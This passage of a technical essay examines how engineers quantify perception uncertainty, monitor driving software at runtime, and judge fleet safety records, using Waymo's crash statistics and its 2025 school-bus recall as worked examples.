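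An ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting values. The software then compares their outputs. If four networks place a cyclist in almost the same spot, the position is probably good, but if their estimates are metres apart, the car should treat the position with caution. The disagreement mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty, since well-trained networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training examples. This uncertainty estimate comes with no guarantee, and it is useful only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes on difficult inputs.

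*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested ensembles and several other methods on images with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose considerably under strong distortion. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary one under medium or strong distortion, so the gain did not come just from the ensemble's size.

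These networks classified single images and did not detect objects in traffic, and methods have changed since 2019. But the basic problem remains that people drive in conditions different from those engineers used to calibrate the network.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer, for instance if the labels omit overturned lorries. Their agreement then raises the car's confidence estimate when it should be lower. Another network trained on the same data would probably fail too.

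### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each estimate a range and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. Suppose engineers have 99 recorded cases in which they know the true distance to a pedestrian. They calculate the size of the network's error in each case and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 1.8 metres, the car adds and subtracts 1.8 metres from every new estimate, so an estimate of 40 metres becomes a range of 38.2 to 41.8 metres.

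The guarantee follows from how the new case's error ranks among the recorded errors. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases was equally likely, then its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error is therefore at least 95%. This holds however the network works and however its errors are distributed, so the guarantee is valid even for a poor network, although the range is wider.

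The 95% is an average over the mix of conditions in the recorded cases. If 10% of those cases were in rain, the range might contain the true distance 98% of the time in dry weather and only 68% in rain, since $0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 68\% = 95\%$. Engineers can calibrate separately for rain, but they need at least 19 rain cases. With fewer, a guaranteed 95% range would have to be infinitely wide.

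Patel and Jung describe two results for changing conditions. Weighting the recorded cases by how much more or less common such inputs have become restores the guarantee. When the cases are not exchangeable, statisticians can still limit how much of the guarantee is lost. Both results require some knowledge of the change, which may not be available when a car meets unexpected fog. A range around a detected pedestrian also doesn't protect a pedestrian the network missed.

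### When a threshold moves to another condition

Engineers can apply the same kind of reasoning to a decision, such as which detections to discard as too uncertain. Patel and Jung studied uncertainty thresholds for discarding detections in their lidar tests. They trained one ensemble of four networks on KITTI and another on nuScenes, and calculated two measures of uncertainty for every detected car.

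The spatial measure is 1 minus the average overlap between pairs of boxes from different networks, so an average overlap of 80% gives 0.2. The existence measure is 1 minus the average confidence, counting a network that found nothing as zero. For example, three networks with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a fourth with no detection give $1 - 2.4/4 = 0.4$. The software discards a detection if the chosen measure exceeds the threshold.

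Patel and Jung wanted to limit the share of wrong detections among those that the software accepts in a frame, averaged over frames. They chose a threshold with a method called Learn then Test, which tests candidates on recorded data, from the strictest to looser ones, until the data fail to show that a candidate keeps to the limit. The method selects the last candidate that passed. If the recorded data consist of independent units, then with a probability of at least 95%, the selected threshold keeps to the limit on data with the same distribution.

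They then used the threshold unchanged in another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The test has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Confidence interval | What engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely within the limit | Use the threshold, if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | Choose a new threshold, restrict the ODD or add a safeguard elsewhere |
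| Not determined | Includes values on both sides | Record more independent data and treat the condition as unverified |

Patel and Jung transferred thresholds between near and far detections, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, which had separately trained detectors. They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before seeing any outcome, and added looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. They repeated each test with five random divisions of the data.

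Neither dataset had enough whole recordings to show whether a threshold met any target limit. By the zero-failure bound, selecting and then testing a threshold for a limit of 1% requires at least 667 recordings, far more than either validation set contains. The KITTI set, with 45 drives, was too small even for a limit of 10%.

Counted in frames, there were enough data for a limit of 1%, but still not for 0.1%. At 1%, the spatial threshold from nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions. Two transfers between near and far distance also failed, one in one division and the other in three, but no transfer between clear weather and rain failed. At the exploratory 10% limit, transfers from near to far distance and from clear weather to rain failed in at least four divisions for at least one of the measures. The reverse transfers held in all five. These counts treat frames as independent, so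 the stated probability of error is not guaranteed.

The thresholds that did meet the 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, and some accepted almost none. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so software that discards every detection meets the limit. Thresholds selected in the same condition also accepted few correct detections, a median of at most 33%, so the transfer isn't the main cause. Each discarded correct detection is a real car missing from the planner's input, so Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects.

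The failures had different causes. Within KITTI, 34% of near detections and 76% of far ones were wrong, and the spatial measure was also worse at separating correct detections from wrong ones for the far detections. Between the datasets, the measure separated them better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but its values were generally lower on KITTI, so the unchanged threshold was too lenient there. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. An engineer who checked only how well the measure ranks detections would have expected better results on KITTI.

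These numbers apply to one network design, and Patel and Jung trained the networks on nuScenes for only about half the configured time. A production detector would probably retain more correct detections, but engineers would still need to test its threshold again in each condition. Using a separate threshold for each condition also requires a way to recognise the condition. The detected box supplies the distance, but the car needs a separate signal for rain, and engineers have to include that signal's errors in the safety calculation.

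### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the network's training and test data. Detecting one could show that the car's other uncertainty estimates no longer apply. A detector may measure how far the input lies from the training data. It may also try to reconstruct the image with a network that learned to reconstruct only familiar images, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar one.

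Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review these methods and expect them to become a vital part of a "safety-cage architecture" around autonomous systems. They see the methods being used in operation to find single anomalous inputs, detect gradual changes in the data, and identify new kinds of scenario. An alarm might start a fallback or call an operator, and repeated alarms might lead engineers to retrain the network and revise the safety case. They distinguish a blurred road sign from a sign that was not in the network's training data, because the car may need to handle the two differently.

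The review also notes that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous, and that a network can fail on a familiar one. Inputs that look much like the training data but mean something else are especially hard to detect. The review criticises researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, and points out that 99% accuracy does not guarantee safety. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector is right about 99% of both familiar and unfamiliar frames, then in a million frames it flags 99 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 10,000 familiar ones. About 99% of its alarms are therefore false. At ten frames a second, a car gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

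Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of runways it had not seen before and added three monitors. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The second checks whether the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges fall within the range of the training images. The third checks for unusual values inside the network.

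The last column of this table follows from their results:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected, share of all images | Correct outputs rejected, share of all images | Wrong share of the accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach path | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network internals | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

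Together, the monitors caught about half the wrong outputs, but they also rejected correct outputs for 31% of all images. The remaining outputs were only slightly more reliable than before. The image-property monitor did hardly better than rejecting images at random, which would have left 20.2% of the remaining outputs wrong. Halving the number of wrong outputs is still useful if the aircraft can briefly do without a new position, but the monitors help little if it needs an output every time.

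Dario and colleagues also distorted the images. In the strongest fog, the image-property monitor caught nearly all the errors by rejecting about 95% of the images, although the network was correct on about 70% of the rejected images. The monitor caught only about 16% of the errors that a medium frosted-glass blur caused. They accept many rejections under such rare conditions but conclude that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use. Their methods were deliberately simple, so more sophisticated monitors may well do better.

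A car can also measure the conditions directly. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes this for automated valet parking. It traces hazards such as hitting a hidden pedestrian back to measurable causes, including fog, rain, light and speed. A probability model combines these measurements with uncertainty about the network and its data to calculate how likely the object detector is to work properly at that moment. A visibility sensor can detect fog without relying on the network. But the model can react only to causes included in it, and its boundaries need review. For example, one boundary learned from simulations places the car outside its operating domain when the vehicle lighting gets brighter, while the limits on fog and sun angle stay the same.

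### Alarms for missed objects

The methods described so far mostly assess outputs that a system has produced. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) instead describes a monitor that estimates whether a lidar detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The monitor does this by summarising the activity inside the detector over four successive frames. In the nuScenes test data, the detector missed at least one road user in this corridor, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres, in about 15% of frames.

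The detector's own confidence was a worse guide than guessing. It scored 0.436 on AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore at least one with a high score. The new monitor reached 0.704. Its false alarms rose steeply with the share of misses that it had to catch:

| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Good frames that also raise one |
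|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95% setting, an alarm raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to about 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative because it lowers the probability to about 4%, but this happens in only about a fifth of frames. Yatbaz and colleagues propose the monitor as an additional signal and say that it is not a safety mechanism on its own. It adds almost nothing to the computing load, so a car could use it to decide how much weight to give another sensor, a use in which a false alarm does little harm.

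### A simple channel that takes over

Engineers can also limit the harm from errors that no estimator catches. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller, which may contain neural networks, does the normal driving, and a simpler one that engineers have examined thoroughly serves as a backup. The designers first define the safe states, then the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. When the system reaches the edge of that smaller set, the simple controller takes over. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of a similar design, with a highly optimised main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

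A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and needs 43 metres to stop has to switch from the learned planner to the braking controller no later than 43 metres from the obstacle. Until then, the planner can control the car without restriction. An engineer can prove that the braking controller stops the car in time without knowing anything about the planner.

The proof assumes that the measured gap is correct. In an aircraft, a few instruments supply most of the quantities that the simple controller needs. In a car, a neural network usually has to find the obstacle first, so the simple controller depends on the least trustworthy part of the system. The car will switch to the simple controller too late if the network places the obstacle too far away, and won't switch at all if the network misses the obstacle.

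Jackson and colleagues concluded that giving the monitor its own, simpler perception system would not work. A monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and catch real dangers in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot do all three. For example, a monitor that brakes when more than 10% of lidar points are close to the car may miss a motorcycle, which accounts for fewer points, and may brake for falling snow. Filtering out the snow requires a more complicated algorithm, which makes the monitor harder to verify.

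### A monitor that demands evidence

Their alternative relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The main system must submit a certificate with every proposed action. To continue straight ahead, it selects lidar points showing that the lane is clear. Each point is evidence that a laser pulse travelled unobstructed to the place where it was reflected. The sensor digitally signs its readings, so the main system can leave points out but cannot invent any.

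The monitor then checks that every point is farther away than the stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane's cross-section, and that the gaps between neighbouring points do not exceed a set size. If all three conditions hold, no object that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance.

Jackson and colleagues built this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped bits of paper in front of it to simulate snow, and the main software removed the points produced by the paper. The remaining points were dense enough for the monitor to let the car continue. They then changed the software so that it wrongly removed thin obstacles, which were plastic cables representing fallen branches. This left a gap in the points, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The researchers proved the monitor correct by hand. It had 32 lines of code, compared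 with 2,162 for the software that prepared the certificates.

The design handles a blinded sensor well, because the car cannot continue without a certificate, which requires lidar points. A network that overlooks an object also cannot produce a valid certificate, because the certificate either includes the object's points, which are too close, or omits them, which leaves a gap.

The guarantee doesn't cover everything that safe driving requires, though. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a tall, thin pole that fits between the points. Another certificate has to establish where the lane is, and Jackson and colleagues had not formally verified that one. The check also covers only objects currently in the lane. In the Tempe crash, the woman was walking towards the car's lane, and a certificate of this kind would probably have stayed valid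 until it was too late for the car to stop.

### Shared sensors, false alarms and unsafe stops

A certificate can be only as reliable as the readings in it. A digital signature proves that a reading came from the lidar, but not that the lidar is aligned. If the lidar is misaligned, the monitor may find a clear path slightly to the side of the real one and approve it. The networks in an ensemble share this weakness because they all receive the same lidar data. So do Tesla's degradation warnings, which rely on camera images to assess the cameras. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the monitor could use an additional sensor of its own. The approach-path monitor in the runway experiment does something similar by using position and attitude data instead of the camera.

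False alarms limit how strongly the car can respond to a monitor's warning. In the earlier illustration, missed objects caused $10^{-7}$ collisions an hour, and one in every 1,000 needless emergency stops caused a rear-end collision. Suppose a monitor prevents half the collisions from missed objects, or $5 \times 10^{-8}$ an hour. If both kinds of collision are equally bad, the monitor does more harm than good if it causes more than one needless emergency stop per 20,000 hours. If the monitor only slows the car gently, and one needless slowdown in a million causes a collision, it can raise a false alarm every 20 hours before the harm outweighs the benefit. This optimistically assumes that slowing gently prevents as many collisions as an emergency stop.

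The measured monitors are far from either figure. Even at the setting that catches only half the misses, the *TRIM* monitor would flag more than 1,400 good frames an hour at two frames a second. Many of these frames would be adjacent and count as one alarm, and requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove more alarms, but the car loses braking distance while it waits. For now, such estimates are better suited to adjusting speed and following distance than to triggering emergency stops.

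Handing control to a person takes time, even if automation complacency has not set in. At 30 m/s, a car travels 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to understand the situation, and it has to keep driving safely over that distance using perception it has just flagged as unreliable.

Stopping can be dangerous too. Braking in the lane needs little perception, but it leaves the car blocking traffic. Pulling over is safer for traffic, but the car has to find a free space and check for cyclists using the same sensors it may no longer be able to rely on. Engineers therefore have to plan how the car will stop before an alarm occurs. On a long bridge without a hard shoulder, there may be no acceptable place to stop, so a car whose visibility estimate is getting worse should slow down or leave the road before it reaches the bridge.

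## Judging operating records before and after release

Tests of a network, a monitor or a fallback each cover one part of the car. A record of real driving covers all the parts together, in whatever rain, darkness and traffic the cars drove through, so engineers don't have to estimate how often one part makes up for another's mistakes. But fatal crashes are so rare that even a car ten times as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 90% chance of driving a million miles without killing anyone.

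### Aircraft failure rates that no test can reach

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what this means for flight software. They were engineers at NASA, and their example is a system that may fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. Running several copies at once shortens the wait for the first failure:

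| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli also note that cost rarely allows testing more than ten copies of a system.

Engineers had hoped to save time by repairing each bug they found, recording how much the failure rate fell, and projecting the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that it would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

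Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatality per million hours, so matching them is 10,000 times less demanding than meeting the target in the aircraft example. A car company can also run thousands of copies of its system at once. Showing that a car meets its target would therefore take a large amount of driving, but not an impossible amount.

### 275 million miles without a death

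In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive without a fatality to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure bound from the testing of networks, a fleet would need about $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or 275 million, fatality-free miles to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release.

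The calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Under that assumption, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the conclusion for an assessor whose only evidence is how far the car has driven without an accident. Assessors usually have other evidence too, such as design reviews, simulations and proofs about the braking controller.

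### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation can include such evidence. The assessor starts with probabilities for the possible fatality rates, called the prior, and updates them as the miles accumulate. The prior normally has to be a complete probability distribution, which nobody can justify in detail, and people tend to pick a mathematically convenient one. When there are few or no deaths to correct it, that choice can largely determine the answer.

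Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask the assessor for just two beliefs about the unknown fatality rate per mile, $X$:

$$\Pr(X \leq \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad \Pr(X \geq p_l) = 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the developers' goal, $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets it, and $p_l$ is the lowest rate any car could achieve, because tyres can burst regardless of the software. In the example, the goal is a hundred times safer than human drivers ($1.09 \times 10^{-10}$), the confidence is 90%, and the lowest possible rate is $10^{-15}$. Many distributions fit these beliefs. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim, so the result holds for all the others.

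For a car without a fatality, the worst case puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the human rate $p$, since a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is at least as safe as a human driver and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each fatality-free mile improves the odds slightly, and after $n$ miles the requirement is

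$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\, e^{n(p-\varepsilon)} \geq 19 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p - \varepsilon} \approx 69 \text{ million}$$

A car that meets the safety goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. A record without deaths is therefore about 2.1 times as likely for the safer car, which is just enough to raise the odds that a car meets the goal, rather than matching the human rate, from 9:1 to 19:1.

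The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the prior. With a prior confidence of 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. At 50%, the formula gives 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure. No number of miles can support a claim that the rate is below the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates in that range.

Deaths reverse the comparison. Zhao and colleagues also considered a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers, with 43 deaths in the record:

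| Method | Human rate, no deaths | 20% below human rate, 43 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Classical statistics, as in the RAND report | 275 million miles | 5.0 billion miles |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 275 million miles | 6.4 billion miles |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million miles | 78.9 billion miles |

They put the difference at 10 to 20 times. The difference arises because the worst-case distribution can now place the whole 90% at the lowest possible rate, $10^{-15}$. A car that safe would almost never have 43 deaths, so the deaths all but rule it out and leave the dangerous car as the better explanation. To restore confidence, the fleet has to drive so far that the dangerous car would have had about 690 deaths. By the same formula, a single death raises the mileage required for the human rate from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

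Zhao and colleagues defend the large number as serving public safety because it avoids hidden optimism. The principle seems right, but the number depends heavily on the lowest possible rate, a value few assessors would think about for long. If that rate were $10^{-12}$ instead of $10^{-15}$, the 78.9 billion miles would shrink to about 45 billion. After 43 deaths in a few billion miles, an assessor should also doubt the original 90%, since a car that met the goal would probably have had at most one death.

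In practice, an assessor would need a justification for a belief of 90%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the work, suggests using a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, like the backup controller in a Simplex design, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor then looks at what share of similar systems, verified the same way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults, and adds the results of simulation. For driverless cars that history is short, and the backup still relies on perception. The 2019 paper calls support for such strong beliefs an unsolved problem. Until somebody solves it, an assessor should probably see the results for beliefs of 10%, 50% and 90% side by side.

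### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, according to the safety data that Waymo publishes. Its comparison with human drivers counts every crash a car was in, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
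| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals from the number of crashes. The injury result corresponds to about 183 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 1,024. If the benchmark is exact, the interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The result for serious injury or death corresponds to only about 3 crashes, against a predicted 58, so its interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

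These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%.

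Waymo's injury rate is also hard to interpret because its cars often drive empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving safer. But pedestrians are outside the car, so empty cars can't explain why Waymo counts only 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against about 93 expected.

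The results have also been stable. In a 2025 paper on 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The current figures are 93% and 96%, although about four-fifths of the miles they cover were not in that paper.

In July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made their own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. It covered 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives overall rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than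 human drivers', perhaps because it had driven few miles there by then. The study supports the injury result, but it cannot confirm the exact percentages for a record five times as long.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so comparing Waymo with it mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than an alert person in a new car. It is a weaker objection to the claim that replacing average driving with Waymo's reduces injuries, because average driving includes old cars and distraction. Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases. Waymo concedes that no comparison is perfect, and it publishes the identification numbers of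 the crash reports so that others can repeat the calculation. This addresses doubts about the arithmetic, but the average can still be good when the software has a rare and dangerous driving behavior.

### Why the record does not settle the question of deaths

At the rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. The record is almost long enough to meet the 275-million-mile requirement, but that requirement allows no deaths, and the record includes at least one. *Data* (2026), an article on Waymo's Phoenix results, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell onto the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled.

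The Waymo seems to have contributed little to that death. But the human figures also include deaths that the surviving driver did nothing to cause, so an assessor who excludes this death has to exclude those too. With one death in the record, the classical requirement rises to about 435 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have at most one death in 271.3 million miles about a fifth of the time.

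The RAND rate is also a poor match for this fleet. It includes freeways, where Waymo makes no comparison, and it counts each death once, while a per-vehicle crash rate counts a two-car collision twice. Waymo reports deaths only together with serious injuries. The 95% reduction in that category makes fewer deaths likely, since most things that prevent severe crashes should also prevent fatal ones. But a few rare surprises of the kind in Koopman's heavy tail could account for most of the deaths without affecting the injury figures. At its spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet could pass 435 million miles in spring 2027, though that total would combine many software versions.

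### New cities, new weather and new software

An average over five areas is weak evidence about the newest one. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. The benchmark predicts only about two serious-injury crashes in that distance, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles, where the benchmark predicts about ten, having none is strong evidence of a reduction. Atlanta's record is long enough to show a reduction in injury crashes of any severity, with about 7 crashes where the benchmark predicts 56.

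The mileage from these cities doesn't show how the cars handle snow. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) points out that it hardly ever snows there, and that the comparison doesn't account for the time of day. A company that expands to a snowy city can reasonably expect its cars to keep their good record at dry intersections, but it starts with almost no evidence of how they drive in winter.

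Zhao and colleagues extended their method to calculate how much of an old record still counts after a change. Suppose 69 million fatality-free miles have supported the claim for one version of the software, and the company releases another. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessment of the old version started from a 90% belief that it met the design goal, while the assessor of the new version believes only that it is probably no worse than the old. The same numbers apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

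Developers replace software much faster than this. Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week in the autumn of 2025, so a version released in late August and replaced in early November could accumulate about 22 million miles. A fleet's record therefore mostly covers software that no longer runs. It is still good evidence of the company's ability to build and repair such software, but using it as evidence about the current version requires a separate argument that the latest change made nothing worse.

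### How an update led to the school-bus recall

Waymo's software release of August 20, 2025 shows how that argument can fail. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

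Neither part was dangerous by itself. The older feature had worked for some time, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. Testing either one alone would probably have missed the problem, and the millions of miles driven before August included no example of the two working together.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its field monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October after noticing that such passes had become more frequent. On October 30, a safety committee approved an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. On December 2, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

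Other records don't fully fit this account. Atlanta's school district counted six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). Any that happened before the August release had another cause. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 cases. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district told NHTSA that five more cases occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo was still installing the fix until November 17, so the month alone doesn't show whether those cars had it.

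NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about a clearer case, involving an empty Waymo in Austin in January 2026. The car stopped for the bus, ahead of any other vehicle, and then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software handled its uncertainty sensibly by requesting help, but the assistant made a mistake that changing the car's priorities could not have prevented.

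### The inquiry into the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to determine whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query, listed as RQ26006 in The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

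Neither statement is enough to judge the fix. Vehicles drove with the fault for about two months before the remedy was complete, and nearly a year has passed since. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the following twelve, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by 75%. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. Schools close for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. The first known case, in September 2025, produced no citation.

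It would help to know how many times, before and after the fix, Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and how many times they passed one illegally. Waymo should be able to produce both counts from its logs. Outsiders could then also check the company's statement, reported by Axios, that the updated cars handle these situations better than human drivers. According to the recall filing, Waymo's safety board reviewed the rates for human drivers, but the filing contains no figures.

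### Monitoring a fleet after release

To find problems before anyone dies, companies and regulators watch leading indicators, which are events that happen more often than serious crashes and tend to correlate with them, such as near misses, hard braking, traffic violations and requests for remote help. Waymo found the school-bus fault through an increase in one of these indicators.

An indicator is useful only while its relation to danger stays the same. In road tests with a human supervisor, the traditional indicator is the disengagement, in which the supervisor takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data, with 528 disengagements, and estimated that the next one would occur after about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Supervisors sometimes take over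 needlessly and sometimes fail to notice a danger. They can also become more complacent as the software improves, so disengagements may fall partly because supervisors miss more dangers. A company that needs a low count has a reason to discourage its supervisors from intervening.

Another weakness of growth models is that they predict from the past trend, which the latest change may have broken. This matters more once a company updates its cars regularly. A model fitted to Waymo's violations in early August 2025 could not have accounted for the August 20 release.

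Incident reporting gives people outside the company some of the same information. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars. Reports can arrive quickly. For example, Waymo told NHTSA about the child in Santa Monica on the day of the crash and filed the formal report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). But many reports concern trivial contact. Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months, and by Waymo's figures, about 41% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The requirement also doesn't cover passing a school bus without touching anything, because that is not a crash. Media reports prompted NHTSA's first school-bus inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, which began in October 2025 (NHTSA, 2025). Somebody had filmed a Waymo turning in front of a stopped bus in Atlanta, close to children who were getting off.

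A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by first installing it in a few cars. This catches common faults but few rare ones. At a fleet total of 50 million miles a quarter, 5% of Waymo's cars drive about 27,000 miles a day. A dangerous error that occurs once in a million miles would take about 110 days to have a 95% chance of appearing in those cars. Once all the cars have the update, the same error would appear about every other day.

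Each update therefore needs tests that don't depend on waiting. Engineers can replay recorded encounters with the new version and compare its decisions with the old version's, starting with every situation that has caused trouble. They should include situations that seem unrelated to the change, since a change to prediction made cars leave school buses too early. They also have to rerun the checks on perception and uncertainty thresholds if the update affects either. A replay cannot show how other road users would have reacted to a new decision, so engineers have to test that through simulation and a cautious rollout.

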